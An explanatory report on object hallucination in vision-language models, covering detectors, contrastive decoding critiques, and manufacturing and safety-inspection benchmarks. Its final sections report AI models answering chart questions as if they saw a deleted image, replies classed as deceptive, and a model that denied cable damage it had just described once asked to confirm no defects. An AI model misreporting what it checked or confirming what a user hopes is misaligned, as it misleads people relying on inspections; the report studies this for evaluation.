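The logit lens decodes a model's intermediate layers into words. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In its last step, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. At the position where the model produces its answer, this shows how the margin between the scores for yes and no changes from layer to layer. On an image patch, it gives the word that best matches the patch's hidden state, such as "scissors" or "strap". Because the matrix is designed for the last layer, a patch that decodes to nonsense may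 still hold the information in another form.

Researchers can also score how far a word depends on the text before it. In information theory, the image's contribution to the next word Y is

I = H(Y | text) − H(Y | text, image)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A small I means that the photograph hardly changed the prediction. To estimate the prediction without the photograph, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, averaged the model's predictions over a set of other photographs, at least one for each kind of object. With COCO's 80 categories, that takes about 80 extra runs of the model for each prediction.

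### The Prelim Attention Score

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, also devised a measure that takes much less computation, the Prelim Attention Score (PAS). "Prelim" is their name for the words the model has already written. When the model names an object, PAS adds up the first layer's attention weights on those words, averaged over the layer's parallel sets of weights. A high score suggests a hallucination. The laboratory's June 2026 announcement, carried in *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), describes PAS as a real-time monitor that could eventually support checks on medical images and engineering diagrams.

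In the tests, three 7-billion-parameter models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra) described photographs from COCO and a similar collection, Pascal VOC. The results below are AUROC values averaged over models and collections. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
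|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the word | 62.2% |
| GLSim | Match between image and object | 65.6% |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the word | 67.4% |
| Internal Confidence | Logit lens on image tokens | 71.9% |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 80.3% |
| PAS | Attention to words already written | 85.0% |

An AUROC of 85% would still mean many false alarms. If the scores for real and hallucinated objects followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the hallucinations would also flag about 27% of the real objects. On a checklist with 931 correct ticks and 8 false confirmations, this threshold would flag about 6 of the false confirmations and 250 of the correct ticks.

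Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested PAS only on descriptions and left question answering to future work. If a model answers a single question with "Yes" as its first word, it has written nothing before it, so PAS is zero whatever the photograph shows. In a checklist completed in one reply, PAS can grow because there are more earlier words to attend to, so the tenth line may score higher than the first even if both ticks are correct. The same effect could have helped PAS on descriptions, if hallucinated objects tend to come late. A detector that used only a word's position would be a useful comparison.

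Other attention shares worked almost as well. On COCO, first-layer attention to earlier output gave an average AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 84.7% for attention to the instructions and 82.1% for attention to the image. Because the shares add up to 1, a change in one tends to come with changes in the others, so these results alone cannot show that reliance on earlier text causes the error. Scores based on the image's contribution to the prediction are more direct evidence because they do not use attention. Three versions of these scores reached AUROCs between 74.5% and 82.2%, so hallucinated objects tended to depend less on the image.

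### Equal attention to real and hallucinated objects

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image about as much when it named a hallucinated object as when it named a real one. They measured this in layers 20 to 27 of the model's 32, where it attends most to the image when naming objects.

The patches that received the attention differed in content. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the logit lens decoded those patches to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, the attention fell on a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to "phone" or anything similar.

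Wang and colleagues turned this difference into a detector. For each object the model names, the software takes the three image tokens with the most attention, decodes each into a word, and compares the words with the object's name. If none is similar enough, it flags the object as a hallucination. On descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, the results were:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
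| Uncertainty Score | 59.7% | 64.2% | 61.8% |
| Internal Confidence | 67.2% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| SVAR | 65.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| Logit-lens consistency | 78.7% | 79.6% | 79.3% |

The method caught about four in five hallucinated objects, and about one in five of its flags was wrong. Neither study compares this detector with PAS, and an F1 score cannot be compared with an AUROC.

The finding of equal attention seems to conflict with SVAR, which detects hallucinations fairly well from attention to the image. The results probably differ because SVAR uses layers 5 to 18. Whether a model seems to attend too little to the image therefore depends on which layers researchers count.

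To find out whether the patches the model attended to caused the hallucination, Wang and colleagues covered them and had the model describe the picture again. In about two-thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared from the description, which suggests that the model had mistaken something in the picture for it, such as a round, ceramic-looking area for a bowl. In the other third, the object stayed in the description and the model's attention moved elsewhere. They attribute these cases to expectation, as when a model adds a microwave to a kitchen that has none. The 2:1 ratio is approximate, because altering a picture may change the description for unrelated reasons. Covering equally large patches elsewhere would show how often that happens.

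Covering patches would be a risky remedy for a checklist. If the detector wrongly flags scissors that are there, covering them can turn a correct tick into a false report that they are absent. If the scissors are missing, covering their loop hides the evidence that it is empty.

### Why attention weights do not prove a cause

An attention weight shows how much one token draws from another, but not what information it draws or whether that information affects the answer. A text token may have absorbed information from the image in an earlier layer, so attention to text can carry visual information too. A third factor, such as blur in the photograph, could also both reduce attention to the image and make the object hard to recognise, in which case forcing the model to attend more to the image would not help.

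Changing the attention and observing the answer is a stronger test. PAI, a 2024 method, increases attention to image tokens and also subtracts the scores that the model gives with no image. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PAI cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.8% to 29.8%, and Wang and colleagues' own method did only slightly better, at 26.8%. These results seem to conflict with their claim that the amount of attention is not the cause. But PAI makes two changes at once, so the results do not show which one mattered.

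### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Many newer assistants write out their reasoning before answering, which adds text between the image and the answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five benchmarks of visual questions, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reasoning model whose attention Liu and colleagues examined gave less weight to the image and more to the instructions than its ordinary counterpart did, and its attention to the image fell further as its reasoning grew longer.

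One way they controlled the length was to edit the model's internal representations. They averaged the hidden states in each layer over long and short pieces of reasoning and took the difference as a direction d. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state S:

S′ = S + α × d

They set α between −0.15 and 0.15, and higher values made the reasoning longer. Accuracy on visual questions usually rose at first and then fell. Leaving the reasoning empty also reduced accuracy, so some reasoning helped these models. The edit is better evidence than a comparison of separately trained models, but it may change more than length. If the long pieces came mostly from hard questions, the direction could also include the model's representation of difficulty.

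RH-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built to study this trade-off, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 questions about what a picture shows. Its summary score, RH-AUC, covers several reasoning lengths. After sorting the results by reasoning accuracy R and pairing each with the accuracy H on visual questions, it computes the area

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

with both accuracies rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The nine models in the main results scored between 0.46 and 0.63. For someone choosing a model for inventories, the plain accuracy on visual questions is more useful, and it ranged from 48.7% to 63.3%. Of the six larger models, the two with the longest reasoning had the lowest accuracy, but their developers had also trained them differently, by having them imitate written reasoning before reinforcement learning.

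Those figures are out of date, since the three models that Guo and colleagues tested on RH-Bench in 2026 scored 76–90%. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues used small models.

*Look on Demand* (2026) points out that some of the loss of attention to the image occurs because the text grows while the number of image tokens stays fixed. If 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens all had equal weight, the image's share would be 91%. After another 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it would be 48%, even if the model could still use every part of the picture as well as before. *Don't Blink* (2026) found that attention to the image kept some predictive value after controlling for length, and was the more important predictor in 10 of 18 comparisons. Length is therefore not the whole explanation, but 10 of 18 is too small a majority to call attention the dominant one.

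Other 2026 papers differ on what the loss of attention means. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports the same drift of attention from the image to the reasoning, while *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) identifies "divergent thinking" as a key cause of the hallucinations. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (October 2026) found no clear correlation between reasoning length and accuracy on visual benchmarks. Similarly, more reasoning effort made no significant difference in the GPT-5.2 test on missing parts. Long reasoning can hurt some models, but the evidence does not support a general rule that shorter reasoning prevents false confirmations.

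### Visual contrastive decoding

If a language prior causes a false confirmation, making the picture harder to see should leave the yes in place or strengthen it. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this idea. It runs the model twice, once with the real image and once with a copy full of random noise, then combines the scores, or logits, for each possible next word:

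z = (1 + α) × z(real) − α × z(noisy)

The weight α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the volunteer asks about the missing scissors, and α is 1:

| Input | Score for yes | Score for no | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Noisy image | 2.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Combined | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 50% |

The probabilities come from 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the margin between yes and no. The noise raised Δ from 1 to 2, so subtracting the noisy scores brought it down to 0. With a slightly larger α, the answer would become no.

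If noise makes the model less likely to say yes, the correction makes a false confirmation more likely. For example, if the noisy scores were 1.0 for yes and 1.5 for no, the combined scores would be 3.0 and 0.5, and the probability of a false confirmation would rise from 73% to 92%.

Two related methods produce the second set of scores differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that seem least informative.

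All three methods usually add a rule called the adaptive plausibility constraint, which discards any word whose original probability is below a fraction β of the top word's. The rule is meant to stop the subtraction from promoting absurd words, but it can also determine the answer. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about an absent cell phone. Sampling at random from these probabilities would wrongly produce "yes" 8.8% of the time. With β at the usual 0.1, the cut-off is 9.1%, so the rule removes "yes" and the answer is always "no". Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word, would also always produce "no".

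### OPERA

Huang, Dong and colleagues introduced OPERA in 2024. It works with beam search, in which the software develops several candidate texts at once, and penalises steps where the model seems over-confident. It doesn't use a second image. The term "retrospection-allocation" in its full name refers to going back to an earlier point and choosing different words.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, OPERA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a hallucinated object from 50.0% with ordinary beam search to 42.9%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share fell from 30.8% to 28.0%. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present (47.3%, down from 49.7%), so part of the gain may come from saying less. Methods like OPERA have little text to act on in a one-word answer, so the caption results don't reliably predict its effect on a yes/no checklist.

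### Do the gains on POPE come from fewer hallucinations?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding improves POPE scores largely by shifting the balance of yes and no answers. On COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers yes to about 40% of the questions, although yes is correct for half of them. A method that makes it answer yes more often can therefore raise its accuracy without making it better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

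Yin and colleagues tested this with two controls that could not plausibly reduce hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results with greedy decoding. The two error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and share of yes answers.

| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | False confirmations, adversarial | Present objects reported missing, adversarial |
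|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% | 23.8% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 81.9% | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| SID | 87.9% | 82.3% | 15.6% | 19.8% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 83.7% | 10.3% | 22.3% |
| Close answers become yes | 89.6% | 83.6% | 16.5% | 16.3% |

On the random questions, changing close answers to yes raised accuracy more than VCD did. On the adversarial questions, which are more like a checklist, VCD more than doubled one model's false confirmation rate, although the method is meant to reduce object hallucination. It also raised the rate from 6.7% to 15.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 5.7% to 9.2% for Qwen-VL, the other two models.

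Even on the random questions, where VCD raised accuracy, the model's false confirmation rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8%, and d′, which measures how well it distinguishes present from absent objects, fell from about 2.75 to 2.45.

This happened because noise made the model answer no more often. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was given only the noisy images, its share of yes answers to the random questions fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. Its false confirmation rate was about 1.5%, no higher than the 2.1% for the clear images. This counts against the simplest form of the language-prior explanation, in which a model that can't make out the image confirms objects that are likely to be there. It does not rule out that language priors affect answers about clear photographs, because "no" is a reasonable answer when asked whether a picture full of noise shows a chair.

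Another set of controls addressed studies that sample words at random instead of using greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues applied the plausibility constraint without any contrast. On adversarial questions about photographs from GQA, another public collection, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for VCD. On the random questions, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, compared with 86.6% for VCD. The constraint thus explains nearly all of the gain on adversarial questions and a little over half on random ones, so Yin and colleagues' statement that it accounts for "nearly all" of the gains is somewhat too strong.

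A follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026), supports the criticism with evidence from inside the model. The researchers used the logit lens to track the margin of yes over no in LLaVA-1.5-7B over 9,000 POPE questions. VCD raised the final margin by an average of 3.32 when the model's yes was false and by 3.60 when it was true. It pushed 96.5% of the false confirmations further towards yes.

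They also replaced the correction with a constant. Adding 0.84 to every margin gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. A constant contains no information about the photograph, so the contrastive methods had shown no benefit beyond what a change of threshold could provide.

The model's hidden states did contain information that a better correction could use. A simple classifier trained on them could tell whether the object was present, with an AUROC of 0.958 by layer 8. That figure may be somewhat high, because the three versions of POPE repeat the same questions about present objects, and copies could have fallen in both the training and test data. The result also does not show that the model uses this information. Still, it agrees with *NoLan*'s finding that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder could often recognise that an object was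 absent when the complete model got it wrong.

Bendre and colleagues found a similar result for captions, where greedy decoding produced fewer hallucinated objects than VCD or SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 22.8% of captions contained a hallucinated object under greedy decoding, compared with 28.8% under VCD. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing VCD's corrections with random numbers of similar spread also worked better than VCD.

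The criticism does not cover every change to decoding. PAI and the method that Wang and colleagues propose both start from greedy decoding, so a switch to greedy decoding cannot explain their gains on captions. On AMBER, both methods also barely changed how many of the real objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned. The criticism applies less to VCD on Shikra, where Wang and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 52.4% of captions with VCD and 58.4% with greedy decoding. But none of these caption results shows that a method reduces false confirmations when the user names the item.

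### A fair test on mostly complete checklists

Accuracy would be an even worse measure on a real inventory than on POPE. The following table applies LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rates on the adversarial questions to 1,000 items, 20 of which are missing.

| Method | Missing items confirmed (of 20) | Present items reported missing (of 980) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.8 | 233 | 76.5% |
| VCD | 4.2 | 147 | 84.9% |

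VCD would appear to improve accuracy by more than 8 points while confirming over twice as many missing items. A fair test therefore has to report the rates of false confirmations and false absence reports separately. Yin and colleagues also recommend counting the correct answers that a remedy turns into errors, since the overall error rate can fall even when a remedy introduces such errors.

The most important control is a change of threshold. Researchers could choose a constant on one set of kits, add it to every margin, and test it on another set. To outperform this control, a remedy would have to confirm fewer missing items at the same rate of false absence reports. Both would need the same decoding, preferably greedy, because a remedy with greedy decoding will often beat a baseline that samples words at random.

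The test also needs about 200 missing items for each method to distinguish a false confirmation rate of 20% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If only 2% of items were missing, that would require about 10,000 items. Photographing 200 ten-item kits before and after removing one item from each would be more practical and would keep each kit mostly complete.

Tests of contrastive decoding and PAS should have the model complete each checklist in one reply as well as answer the items separately. Both methods depend on the text the model has already written, so results from isolated questions may not apply to later items in a list. Researchers can run these tests on open models, but users of a commercial assistant usually can't change how it combines scores or read its attention weights.

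## Tests on assembly, parts-counting and safety-inspection tasks

A set of factory parts, like a first-aid kit, can be checked against a written list of what should be there. One experiment in *FORGE* (Jian, Xu and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark of manufacturing tasks, tested how well five vision-language models could identify missing parts. Each model received a specification for a small assembly that listed every required part, its quantity and its function. The model then saw a picture of the parts and chose the missing one from several options, including the option that nothing was missing.

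The 240 photographs in this experiment show three assemblies: a metal expansion screw, a plastic expansion screw, and a fixture that holds workpieces in a computer-controlled machine tool. The published percentages imply that 180 photographs show a set with a missing part and 60 show a complete set. The second column of the table is calculated from the results for individual parts.

| Model | Missing part correctly named | Missing flat washer correctly named | Complete set recognised | All photographs |
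|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 36.7% | 98.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 87% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Seed 1.6 | 85% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 74.9% |
| Mistral-3-8B | 34% | 36.7% | 8.3% | 27.2% |

The small Mistral model did little better than random guessing, which would score 23.3%. The other four models were good at finding most missing parts, naming the missing screw, nut, anchor or wedge at least 85% of the time and often every time.

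These four models gave a wrong answer for 12–15% of the incomplete sets. Some of those answers named the wrong part, so the models passed a smaller share as complete. Gemini 3 Flash, which reported about 30% of the removed parts as visible in MissingBench-Verified, passed at most 12% of the incomplete sets here. One possible reason is that the specification gives the number of parts, so a model can notice a gap by counting, whereas a photograph of an aeroplane comes without a count.

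Most of the remaining errors involved the flat washer on the metal expansion screw, which also has a spring washer. Of Qwen3-VL-235B's 24 errors on incomplete sets, 23 came from photographs without the flat washer. Jian and colleagues found that models could reliably tell that a washer was missing, but not which one.

On a checklist, that mistake would wrongly mark the flat washer as present and the spring washer as missing. The harm might be small, since a worker who went to look for the spring washer would probably notice that the flat washer was the missing part. The harm could be greater if the assistant answered each line separately, because a model asked only about the flat washer might mistake the spring washer for it and answer yes, and then nothing would prompt anyone to look.

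### Why one model reported parts missing from complete sets

Seed 1.6, a model from ByteDance, named missing parts about as well as GPT-5.2 did, but it recognised only 26 of the 60 complete sets as complete. For the other 34, it reported that a part was missing when it was there. Most of the experiments described so far found the opposite error, with models confirming items that were absent.

Such errors would be a serious problem in a factory where most sets are complete. If 20 of 1,000 sets lacked a part, Seed 1.6 would wrongly report a missing part in about 555 of the 980 complete sets, GPT-5.2 in 196, Qwen3-VL-235B in 147 and Gemini 3 Flash in 16. The last figure is the least certain because it is based on a single error in 60 photographs.

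The form of the question may have contributed. Asking which part is missing assumes that one is, just as "Are the scissors clean?" assumes that there are scissors. A model that goes along with the question will therefore name a part even if none is missing. The same tendency could produce the opposite error in an ordinary checklist question, such as "Is the flat washer there?", where going along means confirming a part that is absent.

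The answer options may have added to this. For the metal expansion screw, only one of the six options was that nothing was missing. That option resembles "None of the above" in HumbleBench, which most models rarely chose even when it was always correct. The format also has no "yes" option, so a general bias towards answering "yes" could not have raised accuracy on the complete sets.

But the format alone can't explain Seed 1.6's errors. Every model saw the same format, and Gemini 3 Flash recognised all but one of the complete sets. Seed 1.6 also did much better on a second group of pictures, which showed screws, washers and nuts as computer renderings from the front, side and top. It recognised 44 of the 50 complete sets there, or 88%.

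Seed 1.6 did worst on the metal expansion screw, recognising only 2 of the 20 complete sets, compared with 24 of 40 for the other two assemblies. The screw assembly includes both a flat washer and a spring washer. If the model mistook the flat washer for a second spring washer, it would conclude that the flat one was missing. This can't fully explain the result, since the rendered sets also contained both kinds of washer. Perhaps the model follows the question's premise mainly when it is unsure what the picture shows, but this is conjecture.

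Jian and colleagues attribute both the washer errors and Seed 1.6's bias to reasoning or a lack of manufacturing knowledge rather than poor perception. Their main evidence is a separate test in which models matched letters marked on parts to positions in the picture. Given a letter, four of the five models found the right position more than 97% of the time. This shows that the models can locate a labelled part, but not that they can tell a flat ring from a split one or recognise an empty space. When given a position instead, Seed 1.6 named the right letter only 42% of the time.

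Researchers could test the effect of the question's wording directly by showing Seed 1.6 the same photographs three times, asking once which part is missing, once whether each named part is present, and once whether the set is complete. If the model reported far fewer missing parts when asked about each one by name, the wording would be largely responsible for the difference.

### Wrong sizes and damaged surfaces

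A part can also be present but wrong, such as a bolt of the wrong length. FORGE's main assembly task tests this by showing a model a set of parts and asking it to pick out the one that doesn't meet the specification. Without any examples, the best of 18 models, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right part in about 58% of the photographs, compared with 29.5% for guessing. The same model scored 90.7% in the missing-part experiment. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a tick for "M12 nut" deserves less trust than a tick for "nut". Jian and colleagues also found that models did worse when the wrong part was a different size or model of the right kind than when it was another kind of part.

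In one published example, a step block in a machine-tool fixture was too large. The model correctly identified the clamp as worn and chipped, but then incorrectly identified a nut as too small. A worker who followed this advice would replace a good nut and leave the oversized block in place.

In the assembly task, adding reference images of a correct set for comparison raised accuracy on photographs for 12 of the 18 models, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 58% to 71%. On the rendered views, references lowered accuracy for 15 of the 18. Jian and colleagues suggest that the extra views confused the models about spatial layout. Anyone who wants to give an assistant a reference photograph of a fully packed kit should therefore test whether it helps with that kit and model.

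Questions about condition were even harder. FORGE asked models to classify the surface of a part as cracked, cut, deformed, dented or good. It simulated the damage on three-dimensional scans and showed the models rendered views. Guessing would score 20%. The best model scored 28% without examples, and the best score with two solved examples was 47%. Simulated damage in a rendering may be harder to see than a real crack in a photograph, but these results do not justify relying on a model's tick for a line such as "torch casing undamaged".

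### Mistakes in furniture assembly

All the models in FORGE are older than the GPT-6 generation. The Furniture Assembly Benchmark, which the nonprofit research organisation Epoch AI published in September 2026, includes results for a newer model. In this test, a model compares a photograph of IKEA furniture with the assembly instructions and has to find what the builder did wrong.

The idea grew out of a staff meeting, according to Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026), a Greek news report. Greg Burnham, one of the researchers, recalled that staff first acted as the AI's "robot" and followed its building instructions almost exactly, often with chaotic results. A colleague then proposed asking models to find mistakes instead.

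The test uses 60 photographs of deliberately misassembled furniture, and GPT-6 Astra came first with 80%, according to *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-generated brief on the Chinese technology news site DoNews. The best model of November 2025 had scored 28%, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). Epoch AI's own newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), also describes models as "a lot better" at spotting such mistakes.

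With 60 photographs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 68–88% for a score of 80% and 18–41% for a score of 28%, so the improvement is much too large to be chance. It is also the best evidence so far that the weaknesses of 2025 models in close visual comparison don't carry over unchanged to late-2026 models.

This result is weaker evidence about missing items. Assembly mistakes include both a bracket facing the wrong way and a bracket left out, and none of these four accounts gives the share of each. If missing parts made up a fifth of the 60 photographs, GPT-6 Astra could have missed all 12 and still scored 80%, or it could have found every one.

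Some failures may also come from misreading the instructions. IKEA's manuals are mostly wordless line drawings, and matching such drawings to real footage is hard in itself. *IKEA-Bench* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) is a separate benchmark that measures this difficulty with 1,623 questions. Checking items against a written packing list doesn't require matching drawings to footage.

If all 60 photographs contain a mistake, as DoNews describes, the benchmark cannot measure how often a model reports mistakes in correctly assembled furniture. A model has to identify the actual mistake to score, but reporting a mistake in every photograph would not lower its score.

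In FORGE, Seed 1.6's tendency to report parts as missing showed up only on the complete sets, so a test without complete sets would have missed it. Adding 60 photographs of correctly built furniture would show whether GPT-6 Astra has the same problem. If it does, a user could take apart a sound bookcase to look for a mistake that isn't there.

GPT-6 Astra took a median of about three minutes per photograph, which DoNews describes as the fastest of the models. According to gen-ai.news, Epoch AI considers the system too slow to guide someone through assembly live. Speed would matter less for an inventory, where a volunteer could photograph several kits and read the results later.

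### Asking an assistant to confirm that nothing is wrong

The way an inspector phrases a question can also change the result. In one example from *RobustMAD*, a July 2026 benchmark, Arunan, Li and colleagues showed a small model a photograph of an electrical cable and asked whether the object had any defects and, if so, what and where they were. The model correctly reported exposed, frayed copper wires at the centre right. They then told it to "Confirm that there are no major defects in the object shown." The model replied that it saw none and added that the insulation was intact.

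The second request is close to what the volunteer with the first-aid kit wrote, "Confirm that each item is there." The model had described the damage when given the first wording, so an inability to detect it evidently can't explain the second reply.

Still, the two requests differ in at least three ways. The second shows what the user hopes to hear, agreeing with it means saying the cable is fine, and it doesn't ask for a location. Asking for a location may have made the model examine the cable more closely. Testing a request such as "Confirm that there is a major defect and give its location" on photographs of cables without defects would help separate these explanations. The example shows that the failure can happen, but a single case can't show how often it does.

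The full benchmark has 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open-ended questions about 410 images from two public collections of industrial products. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and twelve graduate-level reviewers spent about 560 hours checking them. The benchmark is mainly for models of up to about 4 billion parameters, which a factory can run on its own equipment without sending photographs to an outside company.

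One of its four categories consists of unanswerable or ill-posed questions, including ones that mistakenly refer to an object or feature that isn't in the picture. An equivalent for the first-aid kit would be "Is the seal on the eyewash unbroken?" when the kit has no eyewash. A good reply would point out the mistake and direct the user back to what the photograph shows. HaloQuest includes similar questions about everyday scenes, but Arunan and colleagues treat them as a normal part of inspection work, where people phrase things loosely or consult the wrong list.

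The best small models did better than the researchers expected and outscored GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model. One of three recurring failures was that models invented answers to ill-posed questions despite the missing evidence. Another was that they lost track of fine details, especially when the picture was poor. To test this, the researchers repeated the same questions after adding motion blur to half of the images and darkening the rest. Both faults are common in photographs from a busy storeroom.

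Another language model graded the open-ended replies for technical accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance, and style and clarity. These grades are useful for choosing an assistant that writes good inspection reports, but they don't give a false confirmation rate, because a reply can lose marks for being incomplete as well as for confirming a part that is missing.

### When yes means danger

Safety inspections often look for something that is missing, such as a guard rail or a pair of gloves. In an industrial safety benchmark from January 2026, models failed to notice missing helmets and gloves. A missing helmet is both an absent item and a hazard, so an inspector can ask about it in two ways:

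- "Is every worker wearing a helmet?" Here, yes means that all is well.
- "Is any worker without a helmet?" Here, yes means danger.

A model with a yes bias will make different mistakes depending on how the question is worded. If asked whether a worker is wearing a helmet, it will falsely confirm helmets that are not there. If asked whether a worker is missing a helmet, it will raise false alarms about workers who are wearing one.

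In a November 2026 study of construction safety, a Qwen model had an extreme result on a question of the second kind. On one hazard rule, it reported 93% of the real hazards (sensitivity) but correctly passed only 11% of the safe cases (specificity), reporting a hazard in the other 89%.

The model reported a hazard in 93% of hazardous cases (H = 0.93) but also in 89% of safe ones (F = 0.89), so its high sensitivity is misleading on its own. In signal detection terms, it could barely tell hazardous cases from safe ones (d′ ≈ 0.25) and was strongly biased towards answering yes (c ≈ −1.35).

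Suppose an inspector reversed the question and asked "Is the rule being followed?", and the model kept the same lean towards yes and was just as poor at telling safe cases from hazardous ones. It would answer yes in 93% of the safe cases and 89% of the hazardous ones. The table compares the two questions for 1,000 hypothetical photographs, of which 100 break the rule.

| Result | "Is the rule being broken?" | "Is the rule being followed?" |
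|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught (of 100) | 93 | 11 |
| Hazards missed (of 100) | 7 | 89 |
| False alarms (of 900) | 801 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 19.2% | 84.8% |

With the checklist wording, "yes" is usually the right answer, so accuracy rises from 19% to 85%, but the number of hazards the model misses also rises, from 7 to 89.

Neither system would be very useful. With the hazard question, only 93 of the 894 alarms (10.4%) would be real, barely more than the 10% of all photographs that show a violation.

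The second column depends on the assumption that the model leans towards the word "yes". It might instead lean towards reporting danger, perhaps because its developers trained it to be cautious about safety. It would then tend to say "no" when asked whether the rule was being followed, and would raise false alarms under either wording. Distinguishing the two biases requires results for both wordings.

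Asking both questions about the same photograph can help to separate them. Let s be the strength of the visual evidence that someone has broken the rule, k a lean towards reporting danger, and b a lean towards yes. If these simply add up, the margins between the scores for yes and no are

Δ(broken) = s + k + b

Δ(followed) = −s − k + b

Half the sum of the two margins is b, the lean towards yes, and half the difference is s + k, which excludes that lean. Suppose the margin is 1.8 when the question is whether anyone is without a helmet, and 0.6 when it is whether everyone is wearing one. The model answers yes to both, which is a contradiction. The lean towards yes is (1.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.2, and the remainder is (1.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.6 in favour of a missing helmet. Someone who asked only the second question would have received a false confirmation.

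The calculation can't separate k from s in a single photograph. To do that, researchers would need to test the model on a set of photographs in which everyone is known to be wearing a helmet and see whether it still leaned towards reporting danger. The calculation also assumes that a model handles both wordings equally well, but "without a helmet" may be harder for it than "wearing a helmet". A user who can't see the margins can still notice when an assistant answers yes to both questions.

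## Reports from assistants in use and developers' own disclosures

Suppose the volunteer's photograph of the first-aid kit fails to upload, but the packing list goes through. The assistant should reply that no photograph arrived. If it ticks all ten items instead, the volunteer sees the same reply as after a successful check.

OpenAI reported a test of a similar failure in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. The researchers deleted every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. They then counted the replies they classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 86.7% for o3 and 9% for the newer GPT-5 Thinking.

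OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking for this situation by removing important content from some requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The low rate shows that training can reduce this error, but not that the model became better at noticing a missing object in a photograph it did receive. GPT-5 still often failed on the edited images in *Seeing What Is Actually There*.

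Later models in the series did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gave separate results for prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts with lenient ones.

| Model | Answered without the image, strict format | Answered without the image, lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

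OpenAI says strict formats caused part of the increase because GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. The figures partly support this, but GPT-5.2's rate was still 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's with a lenient format. The format also made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's rate, so a strict format doesn't cause the error in every model.

The 9% for GPT-5 Thinking may not be comparable with these rates, because the first card reports how many replies were classified as deceptive, while the second describes the measure as whether the model attempts an answer.

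The volunteer's request to "answer yes or no" is also a strict output requirement, and it doesn't allow the reply "I did not receive a photograph." GPT-5.2's results are a good reason to allow that reply explicitly, although OpenAI tested questions about charts rather than checklists.

### Answering without an image and misreading one

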